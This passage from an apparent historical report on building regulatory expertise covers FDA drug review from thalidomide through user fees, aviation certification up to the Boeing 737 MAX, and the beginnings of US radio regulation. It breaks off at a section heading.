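A deadline like this protects companies from a regulator that delays its decisions indefinitely. But an understaffed agency then lets more drugs through, because an application is approved if the agency doesn't object in time. The FDA received over 1,200 applications in the first year. Ralph Smith, who ran the new drug section from 1950 until the mid-1960s, oversaw more than 7,000 approvals, or roughly nine a week. In 1955 a committee of business leaders and consumers, chaired by a man from General Mills, told the government that the FDA needed at least three times as many staff.

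The agency tested a few products itself before sale. From 1941 it tested every batch of insulin for purity, strength, quality and identity, and a 1945 law extended batch testing to penicillin. These drugs varied from batch to batch, and a laboratory could measure the variation quickly. The programme eventually covered all antibiotics and ran until 1982.

### Thalidomide

Kelsey, who had a medical degree and a doctorate in pharmacology, joined the FDA as a medical officer on 1 August 1960. *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), an article from Washington's public broadcaster WETA, counts seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drug applications. Kelsey remembered twelve or thirteen medical officers, many of them half-time. Pay was low, and the agency relied on young doctors who were starting local practices and could spare half a day. A fair number of reviewers left for drug companies.

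The thalidomide application arrived on 12 September 1960, according to Warsh (2018). The drug was a sleeping pill, already popular in Germany, and the William S. Merrell Company wanted to sell it in the United States. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the application, her second, because she was new and they thought it would be easy.

Three people read it. Lee Geismar, a chemist who had trained in Germany, found mistakes in the company's translations and gaps in the description of the drug. Jiro Oyama, a pharmacologist, asked how well the body absorbed the drug, since a drug that animals barely absorb will look harmless in animals. Kelsey reviewed about thirty reports from doctors, most of which read to her like testimonials. In the early 1950s she had reviewed papers for the American Medical Association's journal and kept an informal list of authors whose work was consistently poor. When she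 got to the FDA, she found some of them vouching for new drugs.

On 10 November, just before the sixty days ran out, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that this neither approved nor rejected the application, but restarted the sixty-day period. Merrell sent more material, which the reviewers also found deficient.

In early 1961 Kelsey found the first sign of actual harm in the British Medical Journal, in a letter about patients who had developed painful tingling in their hands and feet after months on thalidomide. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. Its representative went to Europe and came back suggesting that poor diet might be responsible. Kelsey then reasoned that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, it might also harm a fetus exposed for just as long. She asked what was known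 about its use in pregnancy, but Merrell had a study only of late pregnancy.

By then Merrell was telephoning constantly and complaining to her superiors, who backed her. In November 1961 the drug came off the market in Germany because babies were being born without limbs. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, 18 months after filing it.

The news from Germany surprised Kelsey, who had not measured or predicted the birth defects. She had objected because nobody had shown the drug to be safe. Her review took good judgement about weak evidence and a willingness to annoy a large company. Much of that depended on who happened to get the file, and another reviewer might well have approved the drug. WETA cites historians who found that companies in those years often did their safety tests carelessly and that reviewers often approved the drugs anyway.

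The law also had a large loophole, because a company could give an unapproved drug to any qualified doctor for research as long as the label said so. When the FDA blocked the sale of thalidomide, it did not know how many people were already taking it. Kelsey had asked Merrell who was testing the drug and received a list of thirty or forty names. After the withdrawal it emerged that the company had given 2.5 million tablets to about 1,000 doctors and had told some of them not to bother much with records. More than 20,000 Americans took the drug, and 17 babies were born with defects.

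### Proof that a drug works

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 but had little success in changing the law. The thalidomide story revived his bill, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The statute defined the proof as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a placebo or another treatment. Without the comparison, a doctor can easily credit a drug with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

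The amendments also changed the timing of the agency's work. Companies had to submit details of their trials and the earlier animal studies, report where they were sending the experimental drug, and get patients' consent. Kelsey took charge of a new branch that checked these plans. Drugs were no longer approved automatically when the agency failed to object within sixty days.

The FDA had little of the expertise this required, so it again turned to outside experts. It formed its first advisory committee of outside scientists, under Walter Modell of Cornell, to help carry out the new rules on experimental drugs. In July 1966 the commissioner swore in 65 physicians in one day, several times the number who had been reviewing drugs when Kelsey arrived.

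Some of those physicians worked on the drugs already on sale. Thousands had come onto the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and the FDA had too few staff to review them all itself. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research council, which organised panels of specialists to judge over 3,000 products and more than 16,000 claims. The panels ran no new trials and worked mostly from published research, material from the manufacturers and their own clinical knowledge. They delivered their last report in 1969.

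| Result by 1984 | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 2,225 | 65% |
| Not effective | 1,051 | 31% |
| Still pending | 167 | 5% |
| Total | 3,443 | |

So nearly a third of these products didn't do what their makers claimed, decades after a federal agency had let them onto the market. The expert judgements took about three years, and the legal work took far longer. The FDA did not finish with 90 per cent of the products until September 1981, almost 19 years after the amendments. In 1972 it started a similar review of non-prescription medicines. There were hundreds of thousands of these, so 17 panels judged the roughly 1,000 active ingredients rather than each product.

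Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, doubts that 1962 was as sharp a break as the statute suggests. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, he argues that the agency's scientists were already weighing effectiveness in the 1950s, because they could hardly call a toxic drug "safe" without asking what good it did. He attributes much of the agency's strength to its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies and Congress, which the thalidomide case greatly improved. Firms that respect a regulator's judgement will often redo a study just because a reviewer asks.

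### The drug lag

The new rules made drugs slower and more expensive to bring to market, and economists and doctors soon argued that this harmed patients. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that about 42 new chemical compounds a year had reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year for the rest of the 1960s. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain over the ten years after 1962. He found that Britain had nearly four times as many drugs unavailable in the United States as the United States had drugs unavailable in Britain. People called this gap the "drug lag".

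Defenders of the FDA pointed out that the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962, and that it fell in other countries as well, which suggests that chemists were running out of easy discoveries. They also argued that many of the missing drugs were minor variations or would not have worked. The review of older products supports that last point, since it removed about a thousand of them. Early access also sometimes harmed patients. British doctors began prescribing practolol, a heart drug the FDA never approved, in 1970. It damaged some patients' eyes and others' abdominal linings before its maker withdrew it from general use.

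Both sides were partly right. How right each was depends on how many of the delayed drugs would have saved lives, which a count of compounds can't show because it gives a life-saving drug the same weight as a redundant one. Peltzman's figures establish that something changed around 1962, but not how much of the change was due to the law. Wardell's comparison is better evidence of delay because both countries had the same drugs to choose from, though it can't show whether the British were better off overall.

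Reviewers faced more pressure to avoid approving a harmful drug than to avoid delaying a useful one. Patients harmed by an approved drug can be identified and appear before congressional committees, while those who die waiting for a drug usually never know it existed. Carpenter stresses this imbalance in explaining the agency's caution. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, describes the FDA after 1962 as weighing unsafe approvals against delays and choosing to concentrate on evaluating drugs before sale.

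AIDS changed the politics of drug approval because the patients waiting for drugs were now organised. In 1988 the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power protested at the FDA's offices in Rockville, Maryland, and the agency issued rules that year allowing desperately ill patients to get promising drugs before full approval.

### Britain's voluntary committee

Thalidomide was sold in Britain, which had no drug regulator at the time of the disaster. In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs under Sir Derrick Dunlop, a professor of medicine. The committee had no legal powers, but the drug industry's trade associations promised that their members would not test a new drug on patients or sell it against the committee's advice. Outside experts with a small staff reviewed the companies' evidence. The committee began work in January 1964, about two years after thalidomide was withdrawn.

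Legal power took much longer. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and it came into force in 1971. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, a study of a hormone pregnancy test that stayed on sale for years, reports that the new Medicines Division had a full-time scientific staff with authority to refuse a drug. The division's powers covered only new drugs. The review of older drugs started in 1975, in response to a European directive, and finished in 1990.

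The committee shows that a government can get experts to look at new drugs quickly if the industry cooperates. But it depended on companies wanting its approval, and after thalidomide they had good reason to.

### Paying for reviewers

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. It made companies pay the FDA fees for reviewing their applications and annual fees on their factories and products, and required the agency to spend the money on hiring more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would act on 90 per cent of standard applications within twelve months and on urgent ones within six. The agency hired about 600 reviewers and support staff in the first five years.

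Median approval times fell from about two years in 1993 to twelve months in 1998, according to the FDA. New drug approvals rose from 63 in 1991 to a record 131 in 1996. The extra staff probably explain much of this, but the targets also gave managers a reason to speed up reviews. The two effects are hard to separate because the staff and the targets came at the same time.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) accepts that the fees keep reviews well funded. But it objects that the FDA has to account regularly for its budget to the companies that pay the fees, which gives the industry leverage. Congress also has to renew the programme every five years, and companies help negotiate the terms.

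Research on whether the fees made approved drugs less safe has found mixed evidence. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 3.1 per cent of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees had been withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, that difference could easily be chance. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last weeks before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff replied that they could not reproduce the result from their own records. If the finding holds, it is evidence against the deadlines more than the fees, because a tax-funded regulator could also rush to meet a deadline.

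Tax funding hadn't prevented corruption at the agency either. In the late 1980s, before the FDA collected user fees, five of its reviewers were convicted over illegal dealings with generic drug companies.

### Judging trials that someone else ran

The FDA rarely conducts clinical trials itself. A trial may need hundreds or thousands of patients over several years, and the agency reviews dozens of new drugs at once. The company developing the drug pays for the trial and chooses who runs it, so the result is not an independent measurement. The FDA can still judge the trial competently because it has control at three points where the company might otherwise mislead the agency or itself.

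The regulator gets involved before the trial begins, when its reviewers can object to the choice of patients, the comparison treatment, the number of people in each group or the definition of success. A company that has to name its measure of success in advance can't search through twenty measures afterwards and report the one that came out well.

After a trial, reviewers see individual patients' records as well as the company's summary. Their statisticians can repeat the analysis, check who dropped out and why, and test whether the benefit disappears if they count those people differently. The thalidomide application filled four volumes, each the size of a city telephone book. Kelsey estimated that later applications ran to 150 or 200 volumes.

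The agency also sends inspectors to the clinics, where they can compare a patient's file with what the company submitted. *Investigator Responsibilities in Clinical Research*, a guide for doctors who run trials, says they must keep their records for two years after the drug's approval. A doctor who invents results therefore has to invent matching hospital files too. By 1984 the FDA had a division for these inspections.

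None of this helps when the agency has never heard of a study, as with the thousand doctors Merrell didn't report. The 1962 rules addressed this by requiring companies to register experimental use at the outset, before they knew which results they would want to hide.

The FDA has kept its own laboratories for questions it can easily answer by measurement. In 1967 it opened a centre in St Louis to test large numbers of medicines, mostly to check whether tablets contained what they were supposed to. The centre examined over 7,000 samples in its first year.

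### The dates

Each column in the table starts from the law that gave the regulators a new question to answer.

| Milestone | Vaccines (July 1902) | Contents and labels (June 1906) | Drug safety (June 1938) | Effectiveness (October 1962) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | Already employed: Kinyoun, 1887 | Already employed: Kebler, 1903 | Already employed: pharmacologists by 1908 | Already employed, but only about a dozen medical officers |
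| Own testing facility | Already open, 1887 | Already open, 1903 | Already open by 1908; separate office from 1935 | None for clinical trials |
| First decision on its own measurement | By 1904: within 2 years | By 1910: within 4 years | 1941, insulin batches: 3 years | None; outside panels judged older drugs by 1969: 7 years |
| Able to refuse a product | August 1903: 1 year | Never under this law | 1938 in law, unless the sixty days ran out | 1962 for new drugs; most older drugs by 1981: 19 years |

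The insulin tests measured strength and purity, so they are only a rough match for the question of safety. The American agencies' lags look short because they had at least one specialist before each law passed. The lags look much longer for American patients, who waited 32 years after the first federal food and drugs law for an agency that could block poisonous drugs from the market, and 56 years for one that could block ineffective drugs.

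## Aviation, 1909–2020: public research first, then certification shared with manufacturers

Governments bought and tested airplanes and funded research on them years before any official had to decide whether a civil airplane was safe. When the United States began to regulate civil flying in 1926, it could hire people the Army had trained and use existing public laboratories. As aircraft grew more complicated, American regulators let manufacturers' employees make more and more of the safety findings. Official reviewers examined that arrangement closely after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

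### Research before regulation

The British government set up an Advisory Committee for Aeronautics in April 1909, three months before Louis Blériot flew across the Channel. The physicist Lord Rayleigh presided over it, and the National Physical Laboratory did the experiments. The committee served the Army and the Navy, which wanted airships and airplanes, and it had no authority over private fliers. Civil regulation came ten years later, in 1919, when private flying resumed after the war. New rules required aircraft that carried passengers or goods for hire to have a certificate of airworthiness.

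Congress created the American counterpart, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), in March 1915, through a clause attached to a naval spending bill. It had 12 unpaid members, including four from the War and Navy departments and one each from the Smithsonian Institution, the Weather Bureau and the Bureau of Standards. The founding law provided $5,000 a year for five years, a small sum even then, and Congress funded a laboratory separately.

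Work on that laboratory began in 1917 at Langley Field in Virginia, but the war slowed it, and the first wind tunnel did not open until June 1920. According to NASA's *The First Century of Flight*, the tunnel was more or less a copy of a ten-year-old British design, neither unique nor advanced, and the staff were dissatisfied with its results.

A wind tunnel blows air past a fixed model so that engineers can measure the forces on it. A small model can mislead them, because the air's viscosity, or stickiness, affects a small wing more than a large one. The Reynolds number measures this difference. It is Re = ρVL/μ, where ρ is the air's density, V its speed, L the length of the wing and μ the air's viscosity. At the same speed in ordinary air, a one-twentieth scale model has one-twentieth of the real airplane's Reynolds number. Max Munk, a German engineer at NACA, proposed compressing the air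 to about 20 atmospheres. This makes the air 20 times as dense but hardly any more viscous, so the model's Reynolds number matches the real airplane's. NACA built his Variable Density Tunnel in 1922 and began running it the next year.

A wind tunnel that NACA completed in June 1927 could hold a full-sized fuselage. Work there led to a new engine cover that raised a training plane's top speed from 118 to 137 miles an hour. NACA published its results, so manufacturers and regulators could both use them, but it didn't license aircraft.

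The Bureau of Standards had also worked on aircraft during the war, and *Measures for Progress*, Cochrane's (1966) history of the Bureau, covers its wind tunnel and engine laboratories. *The Altitude Laboratory for the Test of Aircraft Engines* describes one of these, which the Bureau built for NACA to test engines under high-altitude conditions. The government also already had a standard endurance test for engines. McCutcheon (2023) reports in *Selected Early Engines* that an airship engine from an Oakland company became the first to pass this 50-hour type test in 1917, ten years before anyone needed such a test for civil aircraft.

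### The Air Commerce Act and the first inspectors

Through the early 1920s almost anyone in the United States could build an airplane and sell rides in it. The industry itself asked for regulation. Its leaders thought the airplane would never reach its commercial potential unless the federal government improved safety, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents, as well as promoting the industry.

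The secretary, Herbert Hoover, wanted to use the staff he already had. His new Aeronautics Branch had five main units, but only two belonged entirely to it. The other three were in older agencies. The Bureau of Lighthouses ran the lighted airways, the Coast and Geodetic Survey made the maps, and the Bureau of Standards did the research. To head the Branch, Hoover chose William MacCracken, a lawyer and wartime flying instructor who had helped to draft the Act. MacCracken had also helped organise an airmail company in 1925 and served as its general counsel.

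MacCracken hired the first inspector, Ralph Lockwood, on 6 December 1926, at $5,000 a year. Lockwood had flown in the war and then worked as a civilian test pilot for the Army. He inspected and flew his first airplane the next day, more than three weeks before the country had any aviation safety rules to apply. The Branch hired 15 inspectors in the year to June 1927 and hoped to have 50 within another year, according to *The First Federal Aviation Inspector*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Branch's modern successor. A yearbook from the industry's trade association, now called AIA, lists 12 inspectors in January 1928 and 50 a year later, so the Branch reached its target about six months late.

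Keeping engineers was harder than hiring them. Lockwood had left by 1929 to become executive engineer at Fairchild, an airplane manufacturer that had received two of the Branch's first certificates. John Hosch signed the first certificate only two years after graduating in engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he died the following month after an airplane accident on duty.

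Money was not the main constraint after the first year. An FAA chronology puts the Branch's budget at $550,000 in fiscal 1927 and almost $5.6 million in fiscal 1929. But Aviation Week (1929) observed that regulation, the Branch's most important work, got only a small percentage of the total because most of the money went to the airways. Inspectors had to examine new designs, check airplanes already in service, test pilots and enforce the rules. The FAA acknowledges that enforcement got little attention at first.

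### How an airplane got its type certificate

The first rules took effect on 31 December 1926. They required a federal licence for any aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce. A manufacturer who planned to build many identical airplanes could apply for a type certificate covering all of them. The certificate was optional, but a manufacturer without one had to put every airplane through the same analysis and tests.

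The Buhl company of Michigan applied for the first type certificate on 31 January 1927, for an open biplane called the Airster. *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*, a short history of the case, sets out what the rules required. The company first submitted sworn documents, including drawings of the airplane from three sides, a diagram of its balance under different loads, and descriptions of the engine installation, wings, fuselage, landing gear and tail. The Branch promised to keep them confidential.

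The most demanding document was the stress analysis. An engineer calculated the force on each main part of the structure in hard manoeuvres and landings, compared it with the force that would break the part, and signed the result. The Branch's engineers then reviewed the figures and drawings in detail. They could find a weak spar before anyone flew the airplane, but they relied on the company for information about the dimensions and materials.

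An inspector therefore went to the factory to check whether the airplane matched the drawings. If it did, a company pilot flew it first, and then a federal inspector flew it. This order reduced the risk to the inspector, and the second flight let the government observe for itself how the airplane flew. The Branch issued the Airster's certificate on 29 March 1927, 57 days after the application.

After approval, the company had to swear every quarter how many airplanes it had built under the certificate and that none differed from the approved design. It also needed permission for any change. New York's utility commissions were regulating electricity meters in much the same way, except that an airplane also had to carry an inspector in flight.

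The first companies found certificates hard to get, partly because the Branch had so few people and partly because the original rules did not specify how strong an airplane had to be. In October 1927 the Branch published a handbook of minimum engineering standards, which gave designers specific requirements to check their calculations against. The Branch issued 21 certificates that year. The total reached 47 by June 1928, 170 by June 1929 and 287 by the middle of January 1930.

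Federal licensing covered only interstate flying, and in 1928 twenty states had no aviation law. A company could still sell an unlicensed airplane to someone who planned to fly only within one of those states.

### Engines on the test stand

Engines needed separate approval. The Branch accepted any engine that had already passed an Army or Navy test and sent the others to the Bureau of Standards, which began testing them in the year ending June 1928.

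Bureau of Standards staff bolted the engine to a stand that measured torque, or turning force, and ran it with a propeller that absorbed the power and blew cooling air over the cylinders. They calculated horsepower from the torque and speed. Long runs were meant to expose parts that worked well for an hour and then cracked, overheated or wore out. The Bureau considered each engine on its merits, and to pass, an engine needed only sound design, adequate materials, good workmanship and reliable performance.

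The Bureau of Standards (1929) reported that of 24 engine designs it received for testing, 12 failed, 7 won approval, and manufacturers withdrew the other 5. Many of the faults would have been obvious to manufacturers if they had tested their engines properly first. Three of the failed engines later passed after corrections. The Bureau had started with one test stand at College Park, Maryland, and by mid-1929 it had three at Arlington Farms, Virginia, enough to test about one engine a week.

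Half of the engines failed, even though these firms had chosen to submit them and presumably expected to pass. This is some of the best evidence from any early regulator that independent measurement made a difference. The tests could also favour the manufacturer, as when LeBlond rated one of its engines at 60 horsepower and the government approved it at 65.

The arrangement had ended by 1938. Engine rules that the Department of Commerce printed that year required manufacturers to conduct all the tests themselves and to supply or arrange the facilities. By then the larger companies had good test stands, and a public laboratory would have needed many more to keep up. But the government gave up a measurement it had made with its own equipment, and from then on its engineers mostly judged companies' tests instead of running their own.

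### From the accident board to the 1938 Act

Aviation regulators had a check on their work that drug and electricity regulators often lacked, because a failed airplane usually leaves wreckage to examine. The Branch set up a five-member accident board in the spring of 1928. For the first half of that year, it counted 390 civil accidents and 153 deaths, only six of them in scheduled flying. It blamed pilot error for 43 per cent of the accidents, engine failure for 17 per cent and weather for 10 per cent.

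Accidents also exposed weaknesses that certification had missed. In March 1931 a wing broke off a Fokker airliner over Kansas, killing the football coach Knute Rockne and seven others. Inspectors could not check the wooden wing's glued joints without taking off its plywood skin. The Branch temporarily barred airlines from carrying passengers in similar Fokkers.

The Branch also ran the beacons and radio stations that pilots relied on, so it sometimes had to investigate itself. In May 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, as the Branch had become in 1934, mainly blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the Bureau and its navigation aids. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes the agency in these years as hampered by budget cuts and "distracting quarrels".

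Congress replaced the Bureau in 1938 with a Civil Aeronautics Authority, which included a separate Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. In 1940 President Roosevelt gave accident investigation to a new Civil Aeronautics Board and left certification with a Civil Aeronautics Administration, whose work passed to the FAA in 1958. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over investigations in 1967. It became fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, and since then an agency with its own engineers has been able to say publicly that the FAA got a certification wrong.

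### Letting manufacturers make the findings

The Branch first delegated work to doctors. In February 1927 it named 57 private physicians to examine pilots, and by October it had 188. The FAA now calls them its first "designees", meaning private people who act for the agency. Pilots could see a local doctor instead of travelling to a federal one, and the doctors did not have the conflict of interest that arises when a manufacturer's employees certify its aircraft.

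From the 1940s, the government appointed individual employees of manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. These designated engineering representatives might examine a stress report or watch a test, then sign that the result complied with the regulation. The company paid their salaries, but the government chose them, dealt with them directly and could cancel their appointments.

Delegation to whole companies followed in the 1950s. Manufacturers using the "delegation option system" had to follow the ordinary rules in a Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA) manual, except where a separate regulation differed. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 confirmed that the new FAA could delegate such work.

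Reviewers worried about the FAA's competence long before the 737 MAX. In 1979 an engine tore away from a DC-10 taking off from Chicago, and 273 people died. A National Academy of Sciences committee reported the next year that the technical knowledge of FAA staff had fallen behind the industry's, although it accepted the use of designees in principle. In 1993 the General Accounting Office found that the FAA was delegating up to 95 per cent of certification work, and warned that the agency had not defined which critical activities its own staff should take part in.

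In 2005 the FAA adopted a broader scheme, the Organization Designation Authorization, which let authorised companies run internal certification units and choose and manage the units' members. Boeing's unit began work in 2009 and grew to about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had a little over 40 people.

Under the older system, an FAA engineer could telephone the designee who had signed a report and ask about it. After the change, questions tended to go through Boeing's managers. The FAA expected to make up for this by auditing Boeing's procedures, but an audit can show that someone followed the steps correctly without showing whether the engineering judgement was sound.

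### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 as an update of an airliner that had been flying since 1967. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

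The original version of MCAS rarely acted and could move the stabiliser by at most about 0.6 degrees. It was meant for steep turns at high speed and operated only when sensors showed both a high angle between the nose and the oncoming air and strong acceleration. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail has less effect, and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed the acceleration requirement because it was unsuitable at low speed. A false reading from a single sensor could now activate the software, which could act again after the pilots corrected the airplane's trim.

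The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. Boeing had asked the FAA in March 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials concerned still thought MCAS would hardly ever operate.

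The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function. The details were scattered, and nobody updated all of them when the design changed. The panel concluded that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. By late 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the inspector general.

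In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that if MCAS went wrong, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and counteract it within seconds. The NTSB found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not reproduced the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The crews of both lost airplanes had to deal with those warnings as well. Because Boeing expected a quick reaction, it gave the failure a less serious hazard rating, which required less analysis.

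Boeing also did not share everything it knew with the FAA. In September 2020 the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

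A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, less than 20 months after the FAA had certified the model. The FAA was able to analyse the problem after the crash drew attention to it. That December, its engineers estimated that the fleet, if left uncorrected, might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions, and it let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so.

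### Congress's response

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act gave the FAA the power to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and it banned managers from interfering with these employees. It also required the FAA to assign its own advisers to them, which restored some of the older direct contact. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command.

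The Act's most important change was probably to bar the FAA from delegating findings on a new or unusual design feature until its own staff have reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Under that rule, FAA staff would have had to examine the reaction times that Boeing assumed, but the rule still depends on manufacturers to disclose what their designs do.

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to reduce pressure on the unit's members, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff decisions. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. This was a failure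 of manufacturing rather than design, but the NTSB later criticised the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing's. In September 2025 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 airplanes, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing them in alternate weeks.

Software remains a weak point. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* that the FAA already had most of the legal power it needed over AI in cockpits and air traffic control. They worried more about the agency's shortage of in-house expertise and the lack of agreed ways to test such systems.

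### Is delegation worth the risk?

The practical case for delegation is strong. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. One airliner involves thousands of drawings and test reports, most of which raise routine questions with known answers. A manufacturer's engineer also understands the design better than a visiting regulator can, and may be able to consult specialists whom the government could not hire at federal salaries.

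Safety improved greatly while regulators were delegating most certification work. No large American passenger airline had a fatal accident between February 2009 and April 2018. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation after the 737 MAX crashes reported in January 2020 that the system was effective and recommended improving it rather than abandoning it. The safety record makes it hard to argue that delegated certification is reckless in general, but it doesn't prove that delegation helped, since better engines, training and air traffic control also made flying safer.

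Critics of delegation point first to the conflict of interest. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised employees, obtained by the House committee, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Delegation can also weaken the regulator over time, because engineers who read summaries get less practice at finding errors than those who do the calculations, and good engineers may not want a job that is mostly auditing.

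The 737 MAX supports the critics on new features more than on routine work, where federal employees did not need to check every part. The danger in MCAS came from the combination of judgements about how much authority to give the software, how many sensors it needed and how quickly a startled crew would react. No long-established test covered that combination, and Boeing had an interest in avoiding expensive simulator training for pilots. Even a much larger FAA staff could have missed the problem if Boeing had described only the earlier version of MCAS. The FAA would also have needed to require Boeing to report changes, and to have engineers who understood the whole system well enough to ask about it.

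### The dates

Americans waited decades after the Wright brothers' first flight for a civil regulator, but officials moved quickly once Congress had acted.

| Milestone | Event | From the first flight (December 1903) | From the Air Commerce Act (May 1926) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | Lockwood, December 1926 | 23 years | Under 7 months |
| Own testing facility | Engine stand at the Bureau of Standards, by June 1928 | About 24 years | About 2 years at most |
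| First decision on its own measurement | Airster certificate after a federal flight test, March 1927 | 23 years | 10 months |
| Able to refuse a product | First rules, December 1926, for interstate flying only | 23 years | 7 months |

The engine stand belonged to another agency in the same department. NACA's first wind tunnel had opened six years before the Act, but it was for research and played no direct part in certifying the Airster. The inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash. By then the airplane had been in airline service for more than a year.

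## Telephone and radio, 1910–1980: regulating a firm that held most of the expertise

In June 1910 Congress gave federal agencies their first powers over both the telephone and radio. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated the railways, became responsible for telephone companies, and the Department of Commerce and Labor for radio aboard ships. Radio officials could check signals themselves with a good receiver, without much help from the broadcasters. Telephone officials mostly dealt with one firm, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which owned the long-distance network, most of the big local companies, the main equipment factory and the best laboratories. For decades they largely took AT&T's word about what would damage the network.

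### Ship inspectors and a commission without engineers

The 1910 radio law required larger ships of any nationality to carry radio equipment when they visited American ports, starting on 1 July 1911. The website United States Early Radio History notes that the law required certified operators but did not license stations. The Bureau of Navigation was responsible for enforcing it, and its first radio inspectors started work in 1911. Congress began requiring station licences in 1912.

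John Howard Dellinger, who would become the government's leading radio engineer, joined the Bureau of Standards as a laboratory assistant in July 1907, at 21, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *John Howard Dellinger Begins His NBS Career*. When a company asked the Bureau to calibrate a wavemeter, an instrument for measuring radio waves, he got the job because colleagues knew him as the wireless expert. NIST counts this as the Bureau's first radio work. The Bureau later opened two radio laboratories, one for development and one for research and testing. The Institute's *NBS Radio Communication Section Formed* dates their merger to February 1921.

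Officials could measure interference before they had the power to stop it. Federal courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant or hold a station to its assigned frequency. Broadcasters then changed frequencies at will, and Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927.

The Act created the Federal Radio Commission, which had five members and first met in March 1927. It had no money of its own. The commissioners did their own clerical work and borrowed engineers from other agencies for several years, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission*. The acting secretary came from the Department of Agriculture; the commission's *Annual Report* (1927) names him as Sam Pickard. Two of the members who knew most about radio, Admiral William Bullard and Colonel John Dillon, died before the end of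 the year. Many people expected the commission to finish most of its work within a year and leave the rest to the Secretary of Commerce, so there seemed little reason to build a staff.

Dellinger came on loan from the Bureau of Standards in 1928 and was probably the Federal Radio Commission's first chief engineer. He had left the post by 1929, when *Engineering Aspects of the Work of the Federal Radio Commission* (Dellinger, 1929) identified him as its former holder. Charles Jolliffe, another physicist from the Bureau, took the job in 1930.

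The borrowed engineers proposed a plan with 137 broadcasting assignments in each of five zones, or 685 in all. Ten stations in each zone would broadcast full time at 10,000 watts or more, while sixty small ones would each get a third of the day. Some owners thought this too drastic, but the magazine Radio Broadcast argued that it was the least painful plan possible. The magazine also reported on a study of short-wave channels by a naval officer, S. C. Hooper, with help from Dellinger and Jolliffe. The study recommended using only every other channel until transmitters could hold their frequencies more steadily. The number of licences the commission could safely grant therefore depended on how well engineers could control and measure frequency.

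### Measuring a transmitter from a distance

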